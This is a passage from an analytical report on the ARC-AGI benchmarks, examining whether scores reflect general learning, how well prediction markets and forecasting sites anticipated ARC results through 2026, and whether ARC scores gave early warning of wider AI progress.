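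The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten test inputs on 93% of tasks but all ten on only 23%. So on about 70% of tasks, it had either learned only part of the rule or couldn't apply it reliably. If its errors had been random, at its overall accuracy of 63%, it would have solved all ten inputs on only about 1% of tasks, so it must have understood some rules well and many others only loosely.

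These models were far from the frontier, and none of the studies in this group tested a model released after spring 2026. The findings describe models from the period when ARC-AGI-2 scores were still rising and may not apply to those that saturated the benchmark.

### Are there still easy questions that models fail?

In December 2024, Chollet proposed that we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He and his colleagues repeated the proposal a year later. If high ARC scores came from general ability, such tasks should be getting rare outside ARC too.

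In July 2026, it was still easy to find visual problems that people find easy and AI models find hard. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested both on 85 such problems, including counting tangled loops and separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine of the 85, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. These models scored 85.0% and 89.2% respectively on ARC-AGI-2, where they receive each grid as text. A high ARC-AGI-2 score is therefore almost no evidence of how well a model can interpret images.

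On text questions, models have nearly caught up with people. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7%, though from only nine people. Its makers have crossed out their website's claim that people beat every model they had tested.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google looked at both kinds of question. They wrote 544 prompts that are easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a photo that have no steam rising from them, and another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variations.

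The five best of the 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When models had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Small error rates add up over several questions, as failed levels do in ARC-AGI-3. A model that is right 97% of the time and slips at random will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time, which would explain most of the fall from about 97% to 86%. The best models still make occasional mistakes on easy questions, but there is little sign of a whole class of easy question that they consistently get wrong. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that could catch models out, so the error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower. Visual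 perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with it than with text.

By Chollet's test, tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI had become much more difficult to write by late 2026, though people could still write them using images. Practice on ARC can't explain that, because these questions look nothing like ARC puzzles.

### Is practice itself a form of learning?

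One reply to ARC Prize is that preparation is a kind of learning if it carries over to unseen rules. Every hidden task has its own rule, so a model can't solve it by recalling an answer and has to work out which ideas apply and combine them. People also get better at puzzles with practice, and that is normally considered learning.

Mondorf and colleagues found some support for this inside the models. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state after it read a task's three examples, then checked whether tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had similar states. At one layer, two tasks with the same operation were closer together than two with different operations in 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The figure hardly changed when they compared only tasks that looked alike. The model was grouping tasks by what the solver has to do, even across different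 concepts and scenes. Knowledge organised this way could be reused on a new task, but the researchers haven't shown that the model relies on these groupings to find its answers.

The reply doesn't account for how much practice the ability took. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the new tasks. With three examples per task, it solved all ten test inputs on 2% of tasks, and with 24 examples, it did so on 58%. The network learned something real from 24 examples, but a person is expected to solve the tasks with three.

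The Decoder's article on ARC's fall argued that the results show AI research is adaptable and can reach almost any target by combining computing power, synthetic data and search. On that view, the developers did much of the learning, and forecasters should expect models to become good at whatever companies prepare them for, with some delay for each new area.

Early ARC-AGI-3 results fit this view, since models that did very well on the grid puzzles scored almost nothing on the games, though the test setup made the games harder. But models improved very quickly within six months of the launch, which could mean that companies had trained them on similar games or that the models had become better at reasoning in general.

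The Decoder reported that ARC Prize favoured the second explanation for Claude Opus 5 because the model explored and planned more independently and wrote its own equations for reflections. The equations are evidence of learning because they are a general tool that ARC Prize's games don't teach. But a model trained on many mirror games might also learn to write them. The studies above changed only grid puzzles, and a similar experiment on the games would need new games with unfamiliar controls and display. Until someone runs it, the main evidence that ARC-AGI-3 scores reflect general learning is how the models played.

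## How well did forecasters predict the ARC results?

Forecasters predicted the 2025 competition fairly well, but they expected too much of competition entries in 2024 and too little in 2026. Commercial models mostly improved faster than forecasters expected. Some of the forecasters' worst bets came from misreading a question's terms rather than misjudging AI. The groups were small, from four forecasters on one question to 326 traders on another.

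### Guessing the winning score

Good Judgment Open is a website that combines its members' probabilities into a crowd forecast. Its question *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024) covered that year's ARC-AGI-1 competition. The final forecast, from 45 forecasters, gave a 94% chance that the winner would score between 55% and 70%. The winning score was about 53%, which fell in the 40% to 55% range that they had given a 2% chance.

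The winning score was less than two points below the range forecasters favoured, and it would have been inside the range if MindsAI had been eligible. MindsAI scored 55.5%, just inside the range, but did not publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects. The forecasters' main mistake was to be 94% sure of a range whose lower edge was so close to the leading score.

For 2025, Good Judgment Open asked the same question about ARC-AGI-2. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) ran from 18 July to 4 November and drew 17 forecasters. Manifold's play-money market on the same result, *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, had 29 traders. Both resolved to the 20–30% range because NVARC won with 24.03%.

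| Winning score | Good Judgment Open | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 15% | 4% |
| 20% to 30% | 54% | 23% |
| Over 30% | 32% | 72% |

The traders' average estimate was 41.5%, far above the actual score. The comparison favors the website's forecasters, because their figures are from the end of the contest, when they had been able to watch the live standings for months, while the market's figures are from earlier in the year.

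Metaculus, which also collects forecasts without betting, asked for the top score on the public leaderboard on 31 August in *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025). The median of the 124 forecasts was 24%, and half were between 22% and 26.7%. The group gave a score over 30% only an 8.7% chance. Standings published by Chollet and colleagues at some point in the contest show the company Giotto.ai first with 27.08%. If it had reached that score by the end of August, the result was just above the middle half of the forecasts.

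Those standings were also a poor guide to the winner. Giotto.ai, which led them, was not among the top five on the private set, and NVARC, which won, was not yet in the top five when the standings were taken.

### Betting on the wrong leaderboard

Questions about the competition were only about its offline entries, but many people seem to have bet on the commercial models that ARC Prize tests separately.

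Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) was about the competition, but its terms sent readers to ARC Prize's general leaderboard, which also lists commercial models. The 23 forecasters gave OpenAI a 29% chance, Google 17%, Anthropic and xAI 9% each, DeepSeek 6%, Meta 3% and "another organization" 28%. The correct answer was "another organization", because both members of the winning team, NVARC, worked for Nvidia.

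Forecasters gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI a combined 64%, although none of them could have entered its best models, which customers can only reach over the internet. Some of the probability on DeepSeek and Meta was more reasonable, because the question asked whose *model* would do best, and a small team might have won with an open model from one of those companies.

Traders discussed the same confusion under Manifold's 78-trader market *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*. One asked whether it covered any AI lab under any conditions, and others worked out from the Kaggle rules that it did not. Another trader asked what commercial language models had to do with the market. Someone replied that a linked market had risen above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5, and said they had personally lost money when the model disappointed.

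The market resolved NO on 5 December 2025, with the best competition entry at 24%. That same month, two commercial systems, Poetiq's refinement loop and GPT-5.2, passed 50%. A trader who had correctly predicted AI progress in general would still have lost the bet by missing the distinction between competition entries and commercial systems in the market's terms.

### What counted as claiming the Grand Prize?

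For 2025, traders correctly expected nobody to win the Grand Prize. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* had 78 traders and stood at 9%. Polymarket traders bet real money on whether any team would score at least 85% on the private set by 3 November 2025, counting only scores that ARC Prize confirmed. According to Struct, a website that lists Polymarket trades, that market had 326 traders and $135,000 in volume, and the price of "Yes" implied a probability of roughly 5% at first and 0.1% later.

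Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* traded at 55% in December 2025, 46% in February 2026 and 45% in June, by which time it had 83 traders. The best commercial score rose from 54% to about 85% over the same months. Traders may have reasoned that commercial scores were a poor guide to the results of competition entries, which had decided the 2025 markets.

One account bought NO and put the true chance at about 12%. It argued that the best open-source score within the compute limit was 24%, that there were eight months left to gain 61 points, and that ARC Prize, by announcing ARC-AGI-3, had implied it expected the older prize to go unclaimed. But the 24% was the previous year's winning score, and open models had improved a great deal since November. The account was also wrong about ARC Prize's plans, because by 19 March ARC Prize had promised to pay the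 2026 Grand Prize to the top score, whatever it was.

That promise made the market's terms ambiguous. They had two parts:

- The *primary rule* required the winner to score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor.
- The *future changes* rule applied if ARC Prize altered the threshold. The market would then depend on the first "public, binding commitment to pay out" the Grand Prize, or on the payout itself.

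Under the future changes rule, ARC Prize's March announcement arguably settled the market, and a payout was at least close to certain, while the primary rule still required someone to score 85%. A price of 45% suggests that most traders were betting on whether someone would score 85%, whether or not they had seen the new rules. The separate Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3, which nobody won, made the terms even more confusing.

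If the best entry had scored 60%, the two parts of the terms would have led to opposite answers. Chen scored 91.25%, and EconoTimes reported that Chen won the first Grand Prize, so both parts point to YES. But the June price did not reflect only the chance that small teams would reach 85%, because a trader who had read the rules closely would have bought YES for a reason unrelated to AI progress.

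Longer-range markets put most of their probability on the Grand Prize being claimed before 2030. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before 2030?* stood at 80%, with 34 traders. Manifold's *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* gave 40% to 2025–2026 and 38% to 2027–2028, but had only six traders.

### How much does one forecast prove?

The *Brier score* is a common way to grade a probability. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. For the June price of 45% on the Grand Prize,

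$$(0.45 - 1)^2 = 0.3025$$

A constant 50% forecast scores 0.25 on every question, which was better than the traders' score. At the December price of 55%, the traders would have scored 0.2025 and done better than the constant forecast. A ten-point price change in a market with fewer than 90 traders was therefore enough to reverse the comparison.

A single question also can't show whether the forecast was bad. Suppose the true chance in June was 45%. A perfect forecaster would then score 0.3025 in 45% of cases and 0.2025 in the other 55%, which averages 0.2475. That is only 0.0025 better than a coin flip's 0.25, while the score on any one question lands about 0.05 above or below 0.25. It would take roughly 1,600 independent questions to tell the two apart.

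The ARC questions are also far from independent, because NVARC's 24.03% settled the winning-score questions on both platforms, the 50% market, the 2025 Grand Prize market and the Polymarket bet. A forecaster who was right about NVARC's score would have been right on all of them, but would have made only one successful prediction.

Very confident forecasts give more information. For a question with several possible ranges, one version of the Brier score adds up the squared differences between each range's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if the result fell in that range, 0 if not), so the worst possible score is 2. The table compares the scores of three forecasts with the score from giving every range the same probability.

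| Forecast | Brier score | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 winner, Good Judgment Open | 1.85 | 0.80 |
| 2025 winner, Good Judgment Open | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| 2025 winner, Manifold | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The 2024 forecast scored much worse than a forecast made with no knowledge would have. This version of the score gives no credit for a near miss, so it penalizes the two-point error too harshly. But when forecasters put 94% probability on a range, the result should fall outside it only about 6% of the time.

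### One o3 result, three questions

The largest error in timing concerned commercial systems. On Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*, which was about ARC-AGI-1, the median forecast was 8 July 2026, and the middle half of forecasts ran from June 2025 to March 2028. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, when the o3 preview scored 87.5%. That was 18 months before the median and six months before the start of the range. However, only four people had made a forecast.

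A Manifold market on whether an AI would score 85% on the public ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard set a limit of roughly $10,000 per run. The o3 run cost far more, so a commenter suggested that the market should resolve NO. The same result settled the Metaculus question, which had no cost limit.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), a third question with nearly the same title, remained open after the first resolved. Its 19 forecasters estimated 18 June 2026. Someone who looked up "when will AI reach 85% on ARC" in early 2025 could have found that it had already happened, that the result might not count because of its cost, or that it was expected in about 18 months.

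### Stale numbers in the 90% market

The Manifold market *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* had a deadline of April 2026. The upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February, and soon afterwards the market's probability was 57%. It later fell to 18%.

Several traders were automated accounts that explained their bets in the comments. Days after the Deep Think result, one was still buying NO, arguing that the record was 54% and that 43 days were too few for a 36-point gain. Another trader called it a "stupid bot" and pointed to the new score, which left a gap of only 5.4 points. An automated account that considered the smaller gap raised its estimate to about 40% and sold part of its position. But with 27 days left, a comment explaining another NO bet gave the best single-model scores as 30–50%, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had already scored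 69.2% and 77.1%.

The NO bettors were right about the outcome, since no verified score passed 90% until GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% on 9 July. But they were wrong about almost everything else in their reasoning, including how far scores still had to rise, so winning in this market is poor evidence of forecasting skill.

The price also fell because of a ruling on the market's terms, which had nothing to do with AI. A start-up called Confluence Labs had reported 97.9% on the public tasks using purpose-built software. In late February, the market's creator ruled that such software did not qualify, though general tools such as coding agents did. One trader complained that this was not the question they had bet on, and the creator offered to compensate them if they sold at a loss.

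### Forecasts for ARC-AGI-3

Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* relied on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. In spring 2026, when the best verified score was about 0.5%, its 26 traders gave a 15% chance that a model would reach 50% before July and a 52% chance before January 2027. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the record was still only 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at the start of September.

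This was one of the better forecasts in the set. The traders thought a hundredfold improvement within the year was about as likely as not, and they gave the highest probability (37%) to the half-year in which it happened. Extrapolating from the official scores alone would have given a much later date.

In Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, 22 traders put OpenAI at 32%, Anthropic at 26%, Google at 23% and others at 18%. ARC Prize confirmed that OpenAI, the narrow favourite, was first. In April, traders had argued over whether a model running inside external software should count. The market's creator leaned towards counting only verified scores from fairly plain language models.

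A market that accepted unverified scores on public games might have resolved to Anthropic or "Other". In July, about seven weeks before OpenAI's result, Zeng and colleagues reported 99% on the public games with a harness that ran two of Anthropic's models.

The bigger surprise was in Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, where 75 traders had put the probability at 16%. The market would resolve YES if the benchmark's creators judged that at least one model had scored at or above the human baseline. One commenter put the chance below 1%. Another expected scores between 4% and 25% by the end of the year.

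Some of the pessimism came from the scoring rules at launch. A trader who tried one of the games used 469 moves against a baseline of 577 but scored only 76.6%, because the rules gave no extra credit for beating the baseline on a level. ARC Prize loosened the scoring in April, after people had placed their bets. One trader who had bet on NO then sold because a perfect score had become easier to reach. The change annoyed the creator of the 50% market, who adopted the new rules anyway because ARC Prize had not published scores under the old ones.

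GPT-6 came within 0.05 points of the baseline in September, and ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November, both on the Provider Adapter harness. The market's terms don't mention a harness, so the November result satisfies them. A trader who had assumed the Standard harness wouldn't count it, since the best score there was still about 80%. For a YES outcome, the market's 16% price has a Brier score of 0.71.

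### Too fast or too slow?

The table sorts the main forecasts by whether the question limited computing.

| Question | Platform and participants | Forecast | Outcome | Forecasters expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Within competition limits** | | | | |
| 2024 winning score | Good Judgment Open, 45 | 94% on 55–70% | About 53% | Slightly too much |
| 2025 winning score | Good Judgment Open, 17 | 54% on 20–30% | 24.03% | About right |
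| 2025 winning score | Manifold, 29 | Average 41.5% | 24.03% | Too much |
| 85% by November 2025 | Polymarket, 326 | 5%, later 0.1% | Not reached | About right |
| Grand Prize before 2027 | Manifold, 83 | 45% | Paid, top score 91.25% | Too little |
| **Without those limits** | | | | |
| 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | Metaculus, 4 | July 2026 | December 2024 | Too little |
| 90% on ARC-AGI-2 before April 2026 | Manifold, 63 | 57%, later 18% | July 2026 | Briefly too much |
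| 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027 | Manifold, 26 | 52% | September 2026 | About right |
| Human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 | Manifold, 75 | 16% | November 2026, with adapter | Too little |

In 2024 and 2025, inaccurate forecasts for competition entries were too high, and mistaking commercial scores for competition scores would have pushed them that way. But in 2026, the market price for the Grand Prize was too low. The confusion between leaderboards was better known by then, and traders may have given commercial scores too little weight. Commercial models reached 85% in the spring, and open models trailed them by six to nine months, which left a team just about enough time before the November deadline.

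Forecasters mostly expected commercial systems to improve more slowly than they did. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of an estimate from four people and a 16% market price on an event that happened. An event with a 16% chance should happen about one time in six, so the price alone doesn't prove the traders wrong. The reasons they gave are better evidence of a mistake. Traders who bet against a high score often pointed to the size of the gap between the current record and the target, and assumed each remaining point would be harder to gain than the last. But scores on both tests changed little for long stretches and then rose by 30 points or more with a single model release, so the size of the gap was a poor guide to the time left.

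Traders were briefly too optimistic mainly in the 90% market, right after one of those jumps, when the record had risen by 30 points and was less than six points short of 90%. Those last points took until July. Traders seem to have underestimated how suddenly scores could rise from the middle of the range and overestimated how quickly they would gain the last few points near the top.

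## Do ARC scores give early warning of wider AI progress?

ARC scores gave a useful early warning once. In December 2024, o3's jump on ARC-AGI-1 came about seven months before AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and about a year before coding agents became widely useful. Since then, ARC scores have mostly risen alongside or after other abilities. ARC-AGI-2 scores jumped with the same models that improved coding agents, and in July 2026 a model that had just proved a fifty-year-old conjecture scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

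Scores on all three versions also stayed low and then rose within months, so extending the early trend poorly predicted when they would rise.

### Did ARC pinpoint the turning points?

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says the main achievement of its first two tests was to signal the arrival of reasoning models and then coding agents. Knoop went further in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), arguing that ARC finds gaps in what AI can do before the missing abilities become economically useful.

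The case that ARC scores give early warning is strongest for reasoning models. Language models became much larger between 2020 and 2024, but their ARC-AGI-1 scores barely moved, and even in March 2026 the newest models did poorly on it if they answered without reasoning first. ARC-AGI-1 scores therefore responded to the introduction of reasoning and to little else. Broader measures rose throughout 2020–2024, so the flat ARC scores did not mean that AI progress had stalled. The research organisation METR estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of task AI agents could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

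However, the new method was already known before o3's result on ARC-AGI-1. Researchers had published chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, and OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, three months before ARC Prize reported the o3 result. That result was still news because it showed how far the method could go, and Chollet said at the time that all intuition about AI capabilities would need to change.

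ARC-AGI-2 scores gave less warning of the breakthrough in coding agents, which Knoop dates to the models released in November and December 2025. Those models raised the best commercial score from under 18% to between 31% and 54%, so a forecaster would have learned about both improvements in the same weeks.

ARC Prize also settled on this interpretation late. In its review of 2025, published that December, it said that ARC was demonstrating refinement loops, and it mentioned programming mainly through a contest result. By the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it was saying that its earlier tests had predicted coding agents. Scores give much less early warning if people work out what they predicted only after it has happened.

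There is good reason to expect ARC-AGI-2 scores and coding ability to improve together. ARC Prize argued in the same review that AI can reliably automate a kind of work if the model knows enough about the subject and can check its answers. Tests provide such a check for code, and example pairs provide one for grid puzzles. But a forecaster who accepted this argument would have expected good coding agents without looking at ARC scores.

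### Comparing ARC with mathematics

Mathematics is a better comparison than coding because its breakthroughs have dates. The table lists the breakthroughs beside the best verified ARC scores at the time. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are from the Standard harness.

| Date | Result elsewhere | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 16.0% | Not yet released |
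| May 2026 | OpenAI model disproves a 1946 geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős | 85.0% | About 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol proves the cycle double cover conjecture | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| November 2026 | Levent Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | 95.8% | About 80% |

ARC-AGI-2 looks like a fair signpost for research mathematics. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrongly said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. *OpenAI reasoning model disproves 80-year-old Erdős geometry conjecture* (Çıtak, 2026) recounts that episode and the real solution OpenAI announced seven months later. Between the two announcements, the best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from under 18% to about 85%, passing 80% three months before the real solution.

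The Olympiad result doesn't fit this pattern, because it came when the best ARC-AGI-2 score was 16%. Olympiad problems have known solutions and resemble thousands of published ones, so it may be reasonable to treat them separately from open problems. Still, a forecaster in 2025 had no way to know which kind of mathematics ARC-AGI-2 would foreshadow.

ARC-AGI-3 scores clearly lagged wider AI progress. The best official score was about half a percent when an OpenAI model settled the Erdős conjecture. Faisal reports that in December 2026 ARC Prize said the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. If so, models were using those abilities in mathematics before their ARC-AGI-3 scores showed it.

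### How could a model prove a theorem and fail at simple games?

The cycle double cover conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines. In a cube, for example, the corners are points and the edges are lines, and the loops around the six faces together use every edge exactly twice. Several mathematicians guessed in the 1970s that such a set of loops exists for any network, except those with a line whose removal would split a connected part in two. They proved many special cases, but no one proved it in general until GPT-5.6 Sol did so in July 2026.

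The same week, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. These results came from very different conditions.

The model had much more help with the proof than with the games. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* states the conjecture exactly and names the system as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, whereas ARC Prize tested the model at its Max setting. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt let the model divide the work among up to 64 agents and told it to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. In the games, a single model had to work out the goal, and the harness discarded its private reasoning after every move.

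The model also had far more relevant knowledge for the proof. It combined methods that mathematicians had already tried, whereas there is no literature on a game that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected more supposedly hard problems to turn out to have easy solutions, partly because experts avoid problems with a reputation for being hard.

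Finally, a proof is one success that OpenAI chose to publish, while an ARC score is an average over 55 games that the model couldn't choose. A system that can solve one open problem in fifty will produce impressive proofs if a company tries enough problems, but it would score about 2% on a test made of such problems. The proof and the score are therefore evidence of different things, and they contradict each other less than they seemed to.

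ARC Prize's theory about knowledge and checkable answers explains this case well. Graph theory has a large literature, and a proof can be checked. An unfamiliar game has no literature, and players find out whether they have understood it mainly when a level ends. Chollet and Knoop could have predicted that GPT-5.6 would do well at mathematics and badly at the games.

Their theory is harder to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% in the same harness eight weeks later. *ARC-AGI-3* had said in the spring that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, still depended on knowledge of the subject. Either that dependence had weakened very quickly, or Astra had gained relevant knowledge by practising on similar games. ARC Prize has no way to check whether Astra had practised on such games.

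### Was the July score too low?

The 7.8% score also understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, since the model's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI let it keep its memory. The Decoder read Chollet's reply as a concession that ARC Prize's test had put the model at a disadvantage. Much of the July lag therefore came from the test setup.

Sol's play in the July run gave better warning than its score did. The Algorithmic Bridge reported ARC Prize's finding that Sol almost always worked out a game's core mechanics and lost later, when it had to combine what it had learned into a long plan. The spring models had noticed the effects of their moves without understanding their purpose. In one game, Sol found that it had to park certain pieces until it needed them. It was the first verified frontier model to finish a whole game.

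In March, according to TBPN Digest, Knoop said models had improved at perceiving a situation and carrying out a known strategy. He thought the main bottleneck was exploring, finding a goal and inventing a strategy. By July the weak point had moved from finding the goal to carrying out long plans.

The Algorithmic Bridge correctly concluded from this that reaching 50% depended on "scaffolding" rather than more intelligence. OpenAI's experiment with memory supported that view three weeks later.

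### Extrapolating from the first scores

On 9 July, a forecaster had two obvious points for a trend line. Zeng and colleagues give them as 0.51% at the launch on 25 March and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol 106 days later. What score should the forecaster have expected after another 56 days, on 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra's score was out?

A straight line adds the same number of points each day:

$$7.78 + 56 \times \frac{7.78 - 0.51}{106} \approx 11.6\%$$

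Exponential growth multiplies the score by the same factor each day:

$$7.78 \times \left(\frac{7.78}{0.51}\right)^{56/106} \approx 32.8\%$$

The straight line would reach 100% in March 2030, and the exponential, which doubles every 27 days, in mid-October 2026. Astra scored 62.7%, nearly twice even the exponential forecast.

An exponential can't be right for long, because a score can't pass 100%. An S-shaped curve avoids this problem by assuming that the odds (the score divided by its distance to 100%) grow by a constant factor. It forecasts only 27% for 3 September. The table shows how much all three forecasts change if the second point is instead Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on 24 July.

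| Method | Launch and 9 July | Launch and 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12% | 40% |
| Exponential | 33% | 120% |
| S-curve | 27% | 66% |
| Actual score | 62.7% | 62.7% |

With the later data point, the S-curve came within four percentage points of the actual score. But fifteen days earlier the same method had been off by more than 35 percentage points, so luck played a large part in its success. Extended to 9 November, the curve would have predicted 96%, when the best Standard score was about 80%.

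The exponential forecast is also sensitive to the starting score. When ARC Prize launched the test, it announced that frontier AI scored 0.26%, about half of the 0.51% later recorded for the best model. Starting from 0.26% would raise the exponential forecast for September from 33% to 47%. An exponential forecast depends on the ratio between two scores, so an error of a quarter of a point matters far more near zero than near the middle of the scale.

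The record of when models reached each score was also incomplete. In late July, The Decoder reported that Anthropic's "Fable-class" models scored around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. These presumably included Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, when the official record stood at 1.5%. ARC Prize had held off testing Fable 5 because of the dispute over data retention. If it had tested the model at release, forecasters might have seen a score near 20% a month before GPT-5.6 set an official record of 7.8%.

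Early trends also underpredicted later scores on ARC-AGI-2. The best score by a model without added software rose from 2.9% in April 2025 to 17.6% in mid-November. A straight line through those points predicted about 24% three months later, and an exponential predicted about 38%. The actual record was 84.6%.

### Why scores on a bounded test jump

A test score can jump even when the underlying ability grows steadily. Suppose the difficulty of a test's tasks follows a bell curve, with many tasks of middling difficulty and few that are very easy or very hard, and a model solves every task below its own level of ability. If ability grows by one unit at a time, where a unit is the standard deviation of the difficulties, the score changes like this:

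| Model's ability compared with the average task | Score |
|---|---|
| Two units below | 2% |
| One unit below | 16% |
| Equal | 50% |
| One unit above | 84% |
| Two units above | 98% |

Each step is the same gain in ability, but the two middle steps raise the score by 34 points each and the outer two by only 14 each.

ARC's design probably makes the jump sharper. ARC Prize drops tasks that existing systems can solve and tasks that fewer than two people can solve. The remaining tasks are fairly similar in difficulty, so a model that can solve some of them is close to solving most of them. The fixed order of the levels in ARC-AGI-3 adds to the effect.

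The record score on ARC-AGI-2 has passed close to all five rows of the table, at 2.9%, 17.6%, 54%, 84.6% and 95.8%. On this model, ability rose by roughly the same amount at each step, except for a smaller rise at the end. But the steps took seven months, less than one month, two months and nine months. The shape of the curve therefore explains only part of the jump. Ability at these puzzles also grew much faster in the winter of 2025–26 than before or afterwards.

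A sudden rise in a bounded score therefore shows that models have reached the difficulty of that test. To infer that AI progress in general has sped up, a forecaster would need to see a similar rise on tests whose tasks vary more in difficulty.

### What do shorter lifetimes mean?

The time from launch to the first verified score of about 85% has fallen with each version of ARC. The table uses that score for all three tests because their human averages aren't comparable.

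| Version | Launch | Best score in the early record | First score of about 85% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 20% (2020 competition) | 87.5%, December 2024 | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | 84.6%, February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 99.9%, September 2026, with the Provider Adapter harness | 5 months |

In the Standard harness, no model had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by early December 2026, more than eight months after the launch.

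The series is a weak basis for predicting that ARC-AGI-4 will last two or three months, because its first number partly reflects how few people were trying. *ARC-AGI-3* records that the 2020 competition offered $20,000 and that two later contests offered $100,000 each. The prize fund passed $1 million only in 2024, and ARC-AGI-1 fell that year. By the end of 2025, all four major AI companies were reporting ARC scores when they released models. A test that companies compete on will usually fall sooner than one they ignore, even if AI improves at the same rate.

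The drop from eleven months to five also depends on the starting date. ARC Prize released three ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2025, along with a preview competition, eight months before the full launch. Counted from then, ARC-AGI-3 lasted more than thirteen months, longer than ARC-AGI-2 did. Developers knew the format during those extra months, although they had only a few games to practise on.

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to be more durable than its predecessors, with a new format, hidden games deliberately unlike the public ones, and a scoring rule that penalized trial and error. It was still solved quickly, which is evidence that models can now master an unfamiliar closed test within months of its release.

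Each version separates the strongest models for only a short time. ARC-AGI-3 scores were too low to be useful until July 2026, and scores with memory on were too high to be useful from September, so they could have informed a forecast for about two months. On the Standard harness, leading models' scores still differed in November.

### The residual gap

Chollet, Knoop and Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, don't expect any single test to settle whether AGI has arrived. They say the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this gap a moving target by definition. When models close the gap on one version, the foundation looks for another kind of task that people find easy and models can't do. TBPN Digest reports that Knoop thinks the field can declare AGI when ARC can no longer find such tasks.

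ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what frontier models could do, but did not treat its 99.9% score as proof of AGI. The foundation repeated what it had said at the launch, that saturating the test would not prove AGI. If AGI means being able to learn any skill a person can, a perfect score on games covers only a small part of it.

The foundation has made some successful predictions that support this position. In December 2024, when o3 was close to saturating ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote that it might score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, even with a large computing budget, while a smart person would still score over 95%. The o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3% at its medium setting. He was right that o3's score would fall but underestimated how far. He also overestimated people, whose average score was far below 95%.

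ARC scores have a weakness as an early warning because the ARC Prize Foundation chooses tasks that models fail. Every version therefore starts near zero, and a low score at launch can't show how large the remaining gap is.

The effort needed to find the next gap is more informative. ARC-AGI-2 needed only new puzzles in the old format. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation changed the format, set up a game studio and tested about three candidate games for every one it kept. If each new version takes more work and lasts a shorter time, the gap is probably shrinking, even though every launch score is close to zero.

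### Is the test too narrow?

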